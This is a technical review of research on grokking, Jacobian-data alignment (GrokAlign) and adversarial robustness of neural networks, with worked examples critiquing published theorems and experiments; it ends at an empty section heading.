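Longer training does not always make a network more robust. In *GrokAlign*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025) trained a convolutional network with weight decay on a small part of CIFAR10, and its accuracy under AutoAttack declined as training went on.

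## Does alignment between the Jacobian and the data connect feature learning to robustness?

In *GrokAlign*, Walker and colleagues tried to connect the two accounts through the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its input. A network is Jacobian-aligned at an input x if every row of its Jacobian there is a multiple of x. They argue that aligned networks are robust and that growing alignment is a sign of feature learning. They also propose a training penalty on the size of the Jacobian, also called GrokAlign, which makes many networks generalise sooner. The robustness argument holds as long as a perturbation stays inside one linear region, but the feature-learning argument doesn't work.

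### Jacobians and centroids

A network with Jacobian J is aligned at x if J = cxᵀ, where the vector c has one entry per class. Small changes to the input at right angles to x then leave every output unchanged.

Full Jacobians take a lot of computation, so Walker and colleagues track the sum of the rows, μ = Jᵀ**1**, where **1** is a vector of ones. They call μ the centroid because of its role in the spline view of networks. In this view, each layer divides its input space into regions, each with its own centroid. A point belongs to the region whose centroid is nearest, once each distance includes a correction, and a centroid often lies outside its own region. A network is centroid-aligned at x if μ is a multiple of x, and the usual measure of alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two.

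An aligned Jacobian has an aligned centroid, but the converse is false. In the earlier network with seven regions, only neurons 1 and 2 are active at (0.3, 0.6), so the class scores are A = 4x₁ and B = 8x₂ + 1. The rows of the Jacobian are (4, 0) and (0, 8). Their sum, the centroid, is (4, 8), a multiple of the input, so its cosine with the input is 1. But neither row is a multiple of the input, and the difference between the rows, which determines the distance to the decision boundary, has a cosine of 0.6 with the input.

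Walker and colleagues also connect aligned centroids to region migration, the late movement of region boundaries towards the decision boundary. Their evidence is a set of SplineCam pictures in which the regions around MNIST images of the same class become flatter. They didn't measure local complexity.

### Why a limited Jacobian should align

The first theorem concerns piecewise linear networks with no constant term at the training examples, so that f(x) = Jx there. Suppose ‖J‖², the sum of the squared entries of J, can't exceed a limit α at any training example. Walker and colleagues state that a network minimising the cross-entropy loss or the squared error under this limit must be aligned at every training example.

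The reason is that each row of J has a part along x and a part perpendicular to x, and the perpendicular part adds nothing to Jx but still counts toward the limit. Moving its share to the part along x allows larger outputs, which lower the loss if the limit was keeping the outputs too small.

For cross-entropy, the best Jacobian always reaches the limit, because a larger margin always lowers the loss. With ten classes, α = 1 and an input x of length 1, its rows are 0.949x for the right class and −0.105x for each other class. These rows sum to zero, so their centroid is zero and has no direction to compare with x.

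This is a general weakness of centroids under cross-entropy. In a network without biases, x · μ is the sum of all the outputs, and adding the same number to every output doesn't change the softmax probabilities. So the inner product measures a quantity that doesn't affect the predictions.

For squared error, the theorem fails if α is too large. The Jacobian row x/|x|² gives the target output of 1, and its squared length is 1/|x|². If α is larger than that, the network can reach zero loss even when the row has a part perpendicular to x. For example, an input of length 2 needs a row with a squared length of only 1/4. If α = 1, the aligned solution that Walker and colleagues derive has a squared length of 1 and gives an output of 2 instead of 1, so it doesn't minimise the loss. An MNIST image with pixel values from 0 to 1 has a length of about 9, so the limit α has no effect once it allows a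 Jacobian norm above about 0.11.

GrokAlign avoids this problem because it adds a multiple of the average Jacobian norm to the loss instead of setting a limit. Any perpendicular part then costs something, even at zero training error. For a network without biases,

‖J‖² = ‖J⊥‖² + |f(x)|²/|x|²,

where J⊥ is the perpendicular part. So the penalty removes the perpendicular part, but it also holds down the size of the outputs, and either effect could explain faster generalisation.

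### Can one network be aligned at every example?

In the proof, the Jacobian at each example can be chosen separately, but in a real network the Jacobians all depend on the same weights. Two examples in the same linear region share a Jacobian, which can't be aligned with both unless the examples are multiples of each other or the Jacobian is zero.

Adding neurons doesn't always help. For example, a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, one output and no biases can't label (1, 0) and (0, 1) as +1 and (−1, 0) and (0, −1) as −1 while being aligned at all four points, however many neurons it has. Each neuron is active at either x or −x, so the gradients at x and −x add up to the same vector v for every x. Alignment at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) makes v horizontal, and alignment at the other two points makes it vertical, so v must be zero. Since f(x) − f(−x) = v · x, the network then gives x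 and −x the same output and gets half the labels wrong. The function x₁ + x₂ gets all four right but isn't aligned at any of them.

*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, renames the property "normal alignment" and adds the missing condition by proving the theorem only for "sparse" datasets. A dataset is sparse for a class of models if some models in the class are aligned at every example and the loss on each example can change independently of the others.

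They also show that a network with biases can be aligned at every example. For examples of length 1, it has one hidden neuron per example:

ReLU(xᵢ · x − (1 + mᵢ)/2),

where mᵢ is the largest inner product of xᵢ with any other example. This neuron is active at xᵢ and at no other training example, so the gradient there is a multiple of xᵢ. The output weights can then fit any labels.

But this network is a lookup table. If every mᵢ is 0.5, a new input of length 1 activates a neuron only if it lies within about 41 degrees of that neuron's example, and if it activates no neurons, all the outputs are zero. A network can therefore be perfectly aligned at its training examples and still fail on test data.

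The lookup table also needs larger output weights as the examples get closer together, because each neuron's value at its own example, (1 − mᵢ)/2, shrinks. Walker and colleagues conclude that weight decay makes the aligned solution harder to learn on dense data.

### From alignment to robustness

The second theorem in *GrokAlign* assumes a rank-one Jacobian, J = cvᵀ, and again no constant term. The outputs at a perturbed input are then c times v · (x + δ), so the prediction can change only when v · (x + δ) becomes negative. The shortest perturbation that does this has length |x| cos θ, where θ is the angle between v and x. This length is greatest when v points along x and half as large when the angle is 60 degrees.

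In *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) had already proved a more general result for ReLU networks without biases, which doesn't need the rank-one assumption. Only the difference between the two classes' rows of the Jacobian has to align with the input x, because the margin divided by the slope, which estimates the distance to the decision boundary, equals |x| times the cosine of the angle between x and this difference.

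They also tested this relation by fine-tuning ResNet50, an image network, on ImageNet with different strengths of a penalty on the loss gradient. The median alignment rose with the median robustness. In 16 MNIST networks, the alignment also rose but then levelled off. So alignment and robustness are positively related in trained networks, at least on average.

The formula is exact only if the linear region extends as far as the decision boundary, a condition that Etmann and colleagues call "typically violated in practice". They also note that alignment depends on how the pixels are encoded. Subtracting the average image from every input changes the cosine, even if a bias in the first layer compensates and the network's robustness stays the same.

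For a perfectly aligned network, the formula gives a distance of |x|, as if an attacker had to erase the whole image. No accurate network can be this robust if a differently labelled input is closer. In the XOR data that Walker and colleagues use, for example, each input has 40,000 entries. The first two are +1 or −1, and their product is the label. The rest are noise, each +0.05 or −0.05 at random. The input has a length of about 10.1, but flipping its first entry gives an input with the opposite label at a distance of only 2. An accurate network's decision boundary must therefore lie within 2 of the input.

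The ideal network for this task ignores the 39,998 random entries, so its gradient has only two nonzero entries. The gradient's cosine with the input is therefore at most √2/10.1, or 0.14. High alignment is the wrong goal here because a perfectly aligned network would have 98% of its gradient's squared length on the random entries.

The 2026 version of the robustness theorem allows constant terms but has to limit them, because otherwise the most robust function is a constant. If the gap between two classes' constant terms is at most λ times the slope, the distance to the decision boundary can't exceed |x| + λ. Walker and colleagues write that the solution of their first theorem reaches this maximum, but it does so only if λ equals 1/|x|, because the gap in that solution is always 1/|x| times the slope.

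### From alignment to feature learning

To connect alignment with feature learning, *GrokAlign* considers a two-layer ReLU network with one output and no biases, trained by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. The inner product of an input and its centroid then changes at the rate

d(x · μ)/dt = (η/n) Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ),

where K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), η the learning rate, n the number of training examples and pᵢ the predicted probability of the positive class. Walker and colleagues conclude that a changing inner product implies a changing NTK, and so feature learning.

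This doesn't follow. The network has one output, so the centroid μ is its gradient, and without biases x · μ equals f(x). The equation is then the usual one for how an output changes under gradient descent. Outputs change whenever a network learns, even if its kernel is constant.

Alignment can even rise without feature learning, as in the linear model f(x) = w · x, whose centroid is w and whose kernel, x · x′, never changes. If training on the input (1, 0) with label 1 and squared error starts from w = (0.1, 1), it ends at w = (1, 1). The inner product between input and centroid rises from 0.1 to 1, and their cosine rises from 0.10 to 0.71.

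Walker and colleagues tested their claim on a network that learned to tell zeros from ones in MNIST. The inner product changed while the NTK was changing, but this doesn't show that either change is a reliable sign of the other.

The 2026 paper replaces the claim with a weaker one about the network after it has memorised the training data. If the training errors have stopped changing but the inner product changes at a varying rate, the kernel must be changing. The algebra is correct, but these conditions can't occur together under the training that the proof assumes. With very small gradient steps and no weight decay, the training loss stays constant only if its gradient is zero, and then the weights don't change.

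The situation can arise with weight decay, but the conclusion is false. The earlier linear model has two weights and is trained on the single input (1, 0). Its training error is constant once the first weight has settled, but the second weight keeps decaying exponentially. The output at (1, 1), which is also the inner product there, therefore changes at a varying rate even though the kernel is fixed.

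### Experiments on robustness

In the XOR experiment, Walker and colleagues trained a network with 2,048 hidden units on 400 examples, using squared error and a weight decay of 0.1. They measured robustness by adding Gaussian noise to the 39,998 uninformative entries of the test inputs. With weight decay alone, the network became robust late. They explain that weight decay pushes the Jacobian to shrink only after the network has fitted its labels. Adding the Jacobian penalty made the network robust much sooner.

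The noise was random, not adversarial, and it never affected the two informative entries. Any method that shrinks the weights on the other entries should therefore succeed, whether or not it aligns the Jacobian. The network also has a single output, so its Jacobian has rank one from the start, and the experiment can't test the assumption about rank.

In the CIFAR10 experiment mentioned earlier, with 1,024 training images, the network trained with weight decay alone became less robust to AutoAttack, and its Jacobian stayed poorly aligned with the data. With the Jacobian penalty, alignment rose, the Jacobians came close to rank one, and robustness improved. This is better evidence because the attack was adversarial. But the penalty reduces the slopes directly by shrinking the Jacobian, so the experiment can't show whether better alignment also contributed to robustness.

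A penalty on J⊥ alone comes closer to separating the two. Walker and colleagues tried it in 2026 on an MNIST network whose starting weights were twice their usual size. The ordinary penalty on the whole Jacobian produced more alignment and more robustness than the penalty on J⊥ alone, which is surprising if the perpendicular part is the main obstacle. But both methods estimate the Jacobian from random vectors, so some of the difference may come from the quality of those estimates.

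### Blocking and speeding up grokking on MNIST

Walker and colleagues next used the MNIST recipe of Liu and colleagues, with a small training set and enlarged starting weights. When they penalised the Jacobian norm, the network generalised. When they changed the penalty to keep the average norm near five, the network fitted its training data but didn't grok. So a large Jacobian norm can block generalisation in this set-up. Because alignment changed along with the norm, the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

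They then measured how long networks took to reach 85% test accuracy, over ten random starts. Each entry compares a method with the same training without it:

| Loss | Method | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | GrokAlign | 7.56 times fewer | 6.41 times less |
| Cross-entropy | Grokfast | 1.01 times more | 1.03 times more |
| Cross-entropy | Adversarial training | 1.32 times fewer | 1.92 times more |
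| Squared error | GrokAlign | 1.69 times fewer | 1.46 times less |
| Squared error | Grokfast | 1.08 times fewer | 1.05 times less |
| Squared error | Adversarial training | 1.23 times fewer | 1.92 times more |

For cross-entropy, the paper's text gives the time saving as 6.31 instead of 6.41. The Grokfast method amplifies the slowly changing part of the gradient.

The "adversarial training" in this comparison adds random noise to the inputs and does not search for harmful perturbations, so the comparison does not test training on PGD attacks. *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (Tan and Huang, 2023) introduced the method and reports that Gaussian input noise speeds up generalisation on both MNIST and modular addition. On MNIST, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.06 at first, which falls to 0.03 as training accuracy rises.

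Input noise is also closely related to GrokAlign. If the squared error is summed over the outputs and the noise stays inside one linear region, noise with standard deviation σ adds exactly σ²‖J‖² to the expected loss. The two methods may still have different effects, because noise of 0.03 per pixel moves an MNIST image by about 0.84, which probably takes it through many regions. The noise then penalises changes in the output over a wide neighbourhood, whereas GrokAlign penalises the slope at the image itself.

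### Results on other tasks

In 2026, Walker and colleagues repeated the comparison on five tasks with fully connected networks. They replaced noise training with OrthoGrad, the method of Prieto and colleagues that removes the part of each update that only scales the outputs. The table gives the average number of epochs to reach a set test accuracy, with the share of runs that reached it where this was below 100%:

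| Task | No added method | Grokfast | OrthoGrad | GrokAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 148 | 148 | 59 (20%) | 97 |
| Sparse parity | 2,000 | 1,629 (90%) | 242 | 101 |
| MNIST, cross-entropy | 2,070 | 2,230 | 2,570 | 329 |
| MNIST, squared error | 7,630 | 7,300 (10%) | none | 1,170 |
| Addition modulo 61 | 265 | 251 | none | 166 |

GrokAlign was the only method that helped on every task, and it succeeded in every run. But its speed-up ranged from about 1.5 times on XOR to about 20 times on sparse parity, and it also depends on tuning. On MNIST with squared error, the speed-up rose from 1.69 times in the earlier paper to 6.5 times with a modified network and a penalty coefficient 100 times as large.

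The methods weren't tuned equally. The researchers chose GrokAlign's coefficient separately for each task, from 0.01 to 1, while Grokfast ended up with the same settings throughout. They also kept weight decay fixed within each task. Stronger weight decay alone often makes networks generalise sooner, so a fair test would also tune it for the ordinary runs.

GrokAlign may partly work by limiting the size of the outputs, which would also delay softmax collapse, a rounding problem that can stop training under cross-entropy. In the first set of results, the gain was much larger with cross-entropy than with squared error, which fits this explanation. The second set doesn't fit it, because the two MNIST gains were nearly equal and OrthoGrad, which targets the same problem, made the cross-entropy runs slower.

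Mallinar and colleagues had already produced grokking by penalising the Jacobian in *Emergence in non-neural models*. Their penalty was the trace of the average gradient outer product, which is the average of ‖J‖². On modular arithmetic, networks that failed to generalise without regularisation grokked with this penalty, as they did with weight decay. They expect the first layer's weights to follow the average gradient outer product, so penalising either should have much the same effect. This explanation doesn't involve alignment between the Jacobian and the data.

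### A transformer that gains only with fixed embeddings

Walker and colleagues also added the penalty to Nanda and colleagues' one-layer transformer, which learns modular addition. They computed the Jacobian with respect to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the symbols. Centroid alignment changed at about the time test accuracy rose, though less clearly than in their other experiments. The penalty didn't make the transformer grok sooner.

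To explain this, they argue that a transformer can solve the task either with an algorithm built on waves or by treating it as ordinary classification, and that the penalty favours classification. As evidence, they used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the embedding and unembedding matrices were on a few frequencies. The wave-based algorithm should raise this coefficient, but it stayed low with the penalty. When they held these matrices fixed during training, so that the transformer couldn't form its usual waves there, the penalty did speed up grokking.

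A simpler possible reason is that a transformer with trainable embeddings can lower the penalty by rescaling its weights, without becoming less sensitive in any useful sense. If the embeddings double in size and the next layer's weights halve, the Jacobian with respect to the embeddings halves, although the transformer computes the same function. Fixing the embeddings removes this option. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

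A solution built on a few waves can't be strongly aligned with one-hot inputs. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers for addition modulo 97, the final solution needs about 8 directions of the embedding, so the gradient with respect to each number's 97 input entries lies in an 8-dimensional space. If those directions treat all the numbers equally, as waves do, the cosine between gradient and input is at most √(8/97), or about 0.29. Such a transformer can be right on every test example even though its gradient is far from aligned with the input.

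### Is alignment "the cause of grokking"?

Walker and colleagues write in *GrokAlign* that alignment is "the cause of grokking", and they presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Jacobian Alignment Explains Grokking and Centroid Alignment Identifies It*. Their own measurements count against this. They computed the cosines between training images and the rows of the Jacobian in their MNIST networks, and reported the lowest and highest values:

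| Loss | Method | Test accuracy | Lowest and highest cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | None | 88.9% | −0.25 and 0.28 |
| Cross-entropy | GrokAlign | 91.8% | −0.51 and 0.48 |
| Cross-entropy | Noise | 88.0% | −0.25 and 0.27 |
| Squared error | None | 86.8% | −0.17 and 0.27 |
| Squared error | GrokAlign | 88.2% | −0.64 and 0.71 |

The networks trained without GrokAlign also grokked, and their test accuracy was only about one to four percentage points lower. Their Jacobians were far from aligned with the data (a cosine of 0.28, or an angle of about 74 degrees), so alignment can't be necessary for delayed generalisation.

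The theorems don't explain the delay either, because they describe the best solution under a constraint, not how long training takes to reach it. They also concern only the training examples, so a proof that alignment causes generalisation would need a further step from those examples to the test data.

Tan and Huang try to derive generalisation from robustness. They bound the average squared Jacobian norm by the squared weight norm times the sharpness of the loss (the sum of its second derivatives), divided by the smallest squared input length. They then prove that a network that fits its training data exactly also classifies test inputs correctly if they lie close enough to a training example. As the weights shrink, the distance within which this holds grows, so the guarantee covers more of the test set.

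But that distance never exceeds 1, and in modular addition with one-hot inputs, any two different pairs are at least √2 apart, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the test examples. The proof also assumes that the gradient varies smoothly with the input, which isn't true of ReLU networks. Tan and Huang plot a predicted accuracy curve that closely matches a real one, but they chose the predicted curve's constants themselves, so the match is weak evidence.

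The group's later papers make narrower claims. The 2026 paper on sparse data describes alignment as a "structural signature" of networks trained on such data. In one experiment, Walker and colleagues trained networks on 2,000 MNIST images with varying amounts of rotation, shifting and noise. The more they varied the images, the less aligned the networks became. Such variation usually improves generalisation, so alignment can fall while test performance improves.

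Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, use centroids to find the features that a trained network responds to. They average the centroids over a small neighbourhood of an image and display the result as a picture. This picture shows the features of the original image much more clearly when the network was trained on adversarial examples than when it was trained normally. This agrees with the link that Etmann and colleagues found between alignment and robustness.

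In the sparse-data paper, Walker and colleagues also applied alignment to Recursive Feature Machines, the kernel method that groks without a neural network. They replaced the method's starting matrix, the identity, with the covariance matrix of the data. Across a collection of tabular datasets, average alignment rose from 0.31 to 0.38, and the share of correctly classified test inputs that PGD could change fell from 71.6% to 68.3%. Test accuracy also fell, from 84.9% to 83.2%, so the more aligned models were slightly more robust but generalised slightly less well.

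## Does feature learning make networks robust in general?

Feature learning doesn't make networks robust in general. Wide networks that stay in the linear regime are provably fragile under common assumptions, so a network may have to leave that regime to become robust. But on some data, networks that learn features are provably fragile too, even though robust networks exist for the same data. Robustness depends on which features a network learns, and longer training doesn't always change them.

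### Fragility in the linear regime

Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, studied a ReLU network with d inputs and m hidden units,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σₛ aₛ ReLU(wₛ · x),

where each output weight aₛ is +1 or −1 at random. The hidden weights start as standard normal variables, and every input has length 1. A network counts as being in the linear regime if every wₛ is still within C/√m of its starting point, for some constant C.

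They prove that, for any given input, one gradient step of order 1/√d changes the predicted class with high probability. The result covers all networks in the regime at once, including any that adversarial training might find. Perturbations of this size, up to logarithmic factors, reduce accuracy to 10% or less.

The random starting weights cause this fragility. With d = 784 inputs, the starting output is typically about 0.7 and its slope with respect to the input is √(784/2), or about 20. Dividing the output by the slope gives a distance to the decision boundary of about 0.036, which is 1/√784. Training within the linear regime changes the output by at most a constant and the slope by much less than √d, so the distance stays about as small.

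The theorem therefore has little bearing on networks without this random starting function. Kumar and colleagues subtracted the starting output in their experiments, which also removes its steep slope. The learned part that remains has a much smaller slope, according to the bounds in Wang and colleagues' proof. The theorem doesn't show that a kernel solution is fragile in itself.

The theorem also requires a width between d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24), up to constants. If those constants are 1, no width satisfies both bounds until d reaches about 3 million, so for ordinary images the evidence must come from experiments. Wang and colleagues trained networks to tell zeros from ones in MNIST, with images of 25 to 784 pixels, and stopped before the weights left the regime. Test error was below 1%, and the smallest perturbation that changed the classification shrank roughly as 1/√d.

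They then trained networks on adversarial examples, pulling the weights back to within a fixed distance of their starting values after every step. Under attacks of length 0.2, accuracy dropped to zero when this distance was well below 25/√m, but networks whose weights could move slightly farther than 25/√m became completely robust to PGD. For m = 1,000 the threshold is 0.79, less than 3% of the length of a typical starting weight vector. The experiment shows that robust networks exist just outside the linear regime, but not that ordinary training finds them.

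### Larger margins with longer training

Several years before Humayun and colleagues named delayed robustness, Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, argued that longer training could make networks more robust. They studied homogeneous networks, whose output scales as the L-th power of the weights. For labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, the normalised margin is

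γ = minᵢ yᵢ f(θ, xᵢ) / |θ|ᴸ.

Dividing by |θ|ᴸ means that the network can't raise γ just by scaling up its weights.

The theorem assumes an exponential, logistic or cross-entropy loss, no weight decay, and a training loss that eventually falls low enough to guarantee perfect training accuracy. From then on, a smoothed version of γ never decreases, and its difference from γ goes to zero. In the limit, the direction of the weights satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions for maximising γ. The proof covers ReLU networks under gradient flow, but for gradient descent with finite steps it requires a smooth network.

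To connect γ with robustness, suppose the weights are rescaled to length 1 and the output then changes by at most β per unit of input distance. Every training example is then at least γ/β from the decision boundary. For a linear classifier through the origin, γ is exactly the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example, so longer training makes the classifier more robust at that example even though its features never change. In a deep network, γ/β is only a lower bound on this distance.

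Lyu and Li tested this on MNIST with a convolutional network without biases, raising the learning rate as the loss fell:

| Epoch | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000057 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00013 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

Between epochs 38 and 935, the network became more robust on test images to perturbations with a Euclidean length above about 0.2. Its robustness to smaller perturbations barely changed. After epoch 935, the margin more than doubled, but robustness improved only slightly, and at some perturbation sizes not at all. Lyu and Li suggest that β was also changing.

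This is delayed robustness in the strict sense, because clean accuracy had already levelled off. Softmax rounding is an unlikely explanation, because the Carlini and Wagner attack works on the outputs before the softmax and the results were stable across its settings. But the training was unusual. With a constant learning rate of 0.01, the margin reached only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs, not much more than the faster schedule had reached by epoch 107.

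### An example with 100 clusters

A classifier can have a large margin relative to its weights and still be fragile. Suppose inputs have d = 10,000 coordinates and come from k = 100 clusters. The cluster centres μ₁ to μ₁₀₀ are perpendicular to one another and have length √d = 100. Half the clusters are in the positive class and half in the negative class. Each input is a centre plus standard normal noise in every coordinate.

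One classifier combines all the centres into a single direction, u = Σⱼ yⱼμⱼ, and outputs the sign of u · x. At a positive centre μ₁, u · μ₁ is 10,000. Since u has length √(kd) = 1,000, the decision boundary is only 10,000/1,000 = 10 away from μ₁.

Another classifier assigns each input the class of the nearest centre. Any two centres are √(2d), or about 141, apart, and the boundary lies halfway between them, so this classifier withstands perturbations up to about 71.

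The attack that defeats the averaging classifier subtracts 1% of every positive centre and adds 1% of every negative one. An input at μ₁ keeps 99% of μ₁, so it is still much closer to μ₁ than to any other centre. But the averaging classifier adds up the contributions from all 100 centres: 0.99 from μ₁, −0.49 from the other positive centres and −0.50 from the negative ones, for a total of zero.

Both classifiers are almost perfectly accurate on clean inputs. The random noise is about 100 long, ten times the length of the attack, but it typically moves an input by only about 1 along u. Good test accuracy, even on very noisy inputs, is therefore weak evidence of adversarial robustness.

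In general, averaging gives a distance of √(d/k) and the nearest-centre rule gives √(d/2). With one cluster per class, k is 2 and the distances are equal, so averaging shortens the distance only when a class contains several clusters.

### Why trained networks average the clusters

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved that two-layer ReLU networks have this weakness on clustered data. Their theorem assumes nearly perpendicular cluster centres, a constant fraction of the clusters in each class, and at least k(ln d)² training examples. Training uses gradient flow on the exponential or logistic loss and must reach a low loss. The network then converges to a solution that generalises well, but a perturbation along u with length on the order of √(d/k) changes almost every prediction. Up to sign, the same perturbation works on every input and on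 every network that training might reach.

The result holds for networks in the feature-learning regime, whatever their width and starting weights. The proof starts from Lyu and Li's theorem and shows that every network satisfying the KKT conditions is fragile on this kind of data. The late growth in normalised margin therefore leads to a fragile network on such data.

Frei and colleagues also construct a robust network, with one hidden unit for each cluster:

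ReLU(4μⱼ · x/d − 2).

Each unit is active near its own cluster and off at the others. In the 100-cluster example, each cluster centre is a distance of 50 from the nearest point where any unit switches on or off.

Training tends to produce an averaging network because averaging gives a much larger margin for a given weight norm. To give every cluster centre a margin of 1, an averaging network with one hidden unit per class needs a squared weight norm of about 0.28. The robust construction needs about 200, because each of its 100 units requires a large bias to stay off at the other clusters.

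*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) had already proved a similar result for perturbations of the training examples. The proof assumes that the training examples are nearly perpendicular, which limits the dataset to fewer examples than input dimensions. Frei and colleagues removed this limit and extended the result to test data.

These theorems describe the end of training. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) followed gradient descent from small starting weights, with fixed output weights, and proved that the weights of each hidden unit approach an almost equal mixture of the centres in one class. The weights reach this state after about 1/η steps, where η is the learning rate, and stay there for a number of steps that grows exponentially with √k. Throughout that period, longer training leaves the network almost perfectly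 accurate on clean inputs but almost always wrong under attacks on the order of √(d/k).

The assumptions are demanding. Li and colleagues require the dimension d to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. Ignoring constants, 100 clusters would need about 10²⁰ dimensions. Frei and colleagues' conditions would cover the 100-cluster example only if the noise in each coordinate had a standard deviation below about 0.002. But averaging also occurs under milder conditions. In an experiment with 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, Li and colleagues found that each hidden unit overlapped nearly equally with all the centres in its class.

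### Labels and activations that separate the clusters

More detailed labels can prevent averaging. Li and colleagues prove that gradient descent learns each cluster centre separately if every training example is labelled with its cluster. Merging the cluster predictions into two classes then gives a classifier that withstands perturbations on the order of √d, which is the best possible up to a constant.

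Cluster labels don't guarantee robustness by themselves. Li and colleagues construct a network that predicts every cluster correctly but is fragile, because each unit combines the centre of its own cluster with the sum of all the cluster centres in its class. Gradient descent from small weights does not reach this solution.

In a test of how labels affect image networks, ResNet18 networks trained on the original ten labels of CIFAR10 or MNIST were more robust on two-class versions of these tasks than networks trained on only the two merged labels. The two-class versions merged CIFAR10's ten classes into two and sorted MNIST digits into odd and even. The attack was ordinary PGD, so differences in the size of the outputs could account for part of the gap in robustness.

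Changing the activation can also separate the clusters. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, used hidden units of the form

ReLU(w · x)ᵖ / |w|ᵖ⁻¹,

which are ordinary ReLU units when p = 1. Early in training from small weights, each unit turns towards a weighted sum of the training examples that activate it. The weight of an example is proportional to the (p − 1)-th power of the cosine between the example and w. Suppose that a unit has a cosine of 0.6 with one centre and 0.3 with another centre of the same class. With p = 1, both centres pull equally, and the unit moves towards their average. With p = 3, the nearer centre pulls four times as strongly, so the unit tends to align with it alone.

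This was still partly a conjecture in 2024. In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) proved that for p above 2, gradient flow converges to a classifier that is nearly as robust as possible. The theorem assumes perpendicular centres of length 1, little spread within clusters, equal numbers of examples from each cluster, squared error and small starting weights. They also proved that no accurate classifier can withstand perturbations of length √2/2, or about 0.71, on such data. In the 100-cluster example, the centres are 100 times longer, so this limit is about 71.

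In tests on 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, a two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer one, a network with a different S-shaped activation and a linear classifier all failed to become robust. The network with p = 3 came close to the theoretical limit. Both the ReLU network and the p = 3 network learn features from small starting weights, so being in the feature-learning regime doesn't determine whether a network is robust.

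The benefit also appears on data that don't fit the theory. When Min and Vidal trained networks to sort MNIST digits into odd and even, larger values of p made the networks more robust and slightly more accurate on clean data, even though the hidden units didn't learn individual digits.

### Low-dimensional features

Patel and Montúfar give a more general theoretical argument that feature learning improves robustness. They define the local rank of a layer as the number of independent directions in which its pre-activations can change when the input changes slightly. They prove that a low local rank limits local complexity, which they define as the density of region boundaries near the data. Low local complexity helps to limit the network's average slope.

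For a network with one input, they also prove a direct link from slope to robustness. Suppose the output at x is above γ and the density of the data is at least c everywhere within ε of x. If the average slope over the data is at most cγ, the network does not assign the opposite class to any point within ε of x. The output would have to fall by more than γ to reach the decision boundary, which would push the average slope above cγ.

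This argument doesn't apply to images. When a network has many inputs, its output can fall steeply along a narrow path that contains almost none of the data. An attacker can follow that path even though it hardly affects the average slope.

Low-dimensional features aren't always the robust ones either. In the 100-cluster example, the averaging network's hidden layer has a local rank of 2, while the robust network's has a local rank of 100. Among Min and Vidal's MNIST networks, the more robust ones also had hidden activations that spread over more dimensions across the dataset.

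Local complexity does better than local rank in the 100-cluster example. In the averaging network, the boundary of the hidden unit for the negative class passes through every positive centre, because the centres are perpendicular. In the robust network, every boundary is a distance of 50 from the centres. The robust network therefore has a lower density of boundaries near the data, even though it has many more hidden units.

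Patel and Montúfar tentatively explain why boundaries might become sparser late in training. They show that the weight norm limits local complexity. If a known estimate of the late weight norm applies, this limit grows only as log(1/λ), where λ is the weight decay. The estimate comes from a theorem by Lyu, Jin and colleagues about early and late solutions. The theorem requires smooth networks, so the argument is heuristic for ReLU networks. Patel and Montúfar also say that local complexity, rank and slope were related in a more complicated way in some of their experiments.

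### When accuracy and robustness conflict

The nearest-centre rule is both accurate and robust on clustered data, but some other data force a choice between the two. Suppose the first coordinate of an input is +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. Another 10,000 coordinates each equal 0.05 times the label plus standard normal noise. Each is almost useless alone, but the sign of their sum matches the label more than 99.9999% of the time.

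An attacker who can change every coordinate by 0.1 can turn each 0.05 into −0.05. The 10,000 weak coordinates then look exactly like those of the opposite class, and a classifier that relies on their sum is almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate is 90% accurate with or without the attack. Any classifier that exceeds 90% must use the weak coordinates, which the attacker controls. If a network learned the strong coordinate first and the weak ones later, longer training would raise its clean accuracy and reduce its robustness.

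Min and Vidal (2025) cite proofs that such a conflict is unavoidable for certain tasks. They also cite a result that it disappears when each class is concentrated in a set of small volume and the sets for different classes are at least 2r apart, because some accurate classifier then withstands all perturbations up to length r. But ordinary training doesn't always find such a classifier, as the ReLU networks on clustered data show. Humayun and colleagues themselves note that robustness isn't guaranteed to emerge with generalisation.

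Longer training can also reduce robustness when it uses adversarial examples. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, called this "robust overfitting". In their example, the learning rate dropped at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first drop, the network misclassified 43.2% of test images under a 10-step PGD attack with ε = 8/255. By the end of training, it misclassified 51.4%. The loss on adversarial versions of the training images kept falling during this time, so the network was becoming less robust around new images even as it became more robust around its training images.

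This is the opposite of delayed robustness, but the two findings don't contradict each other, because the networks in the delayed-robustness experiments trained only on clean images. Rice and colleagues also found that the timing of robust overfitting seemed closely tied to the learning-rate schedule. Still, robust overfitting rules out a general rule that robustness on test data improves with longer training.

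### Robustness as an explanation of grokking

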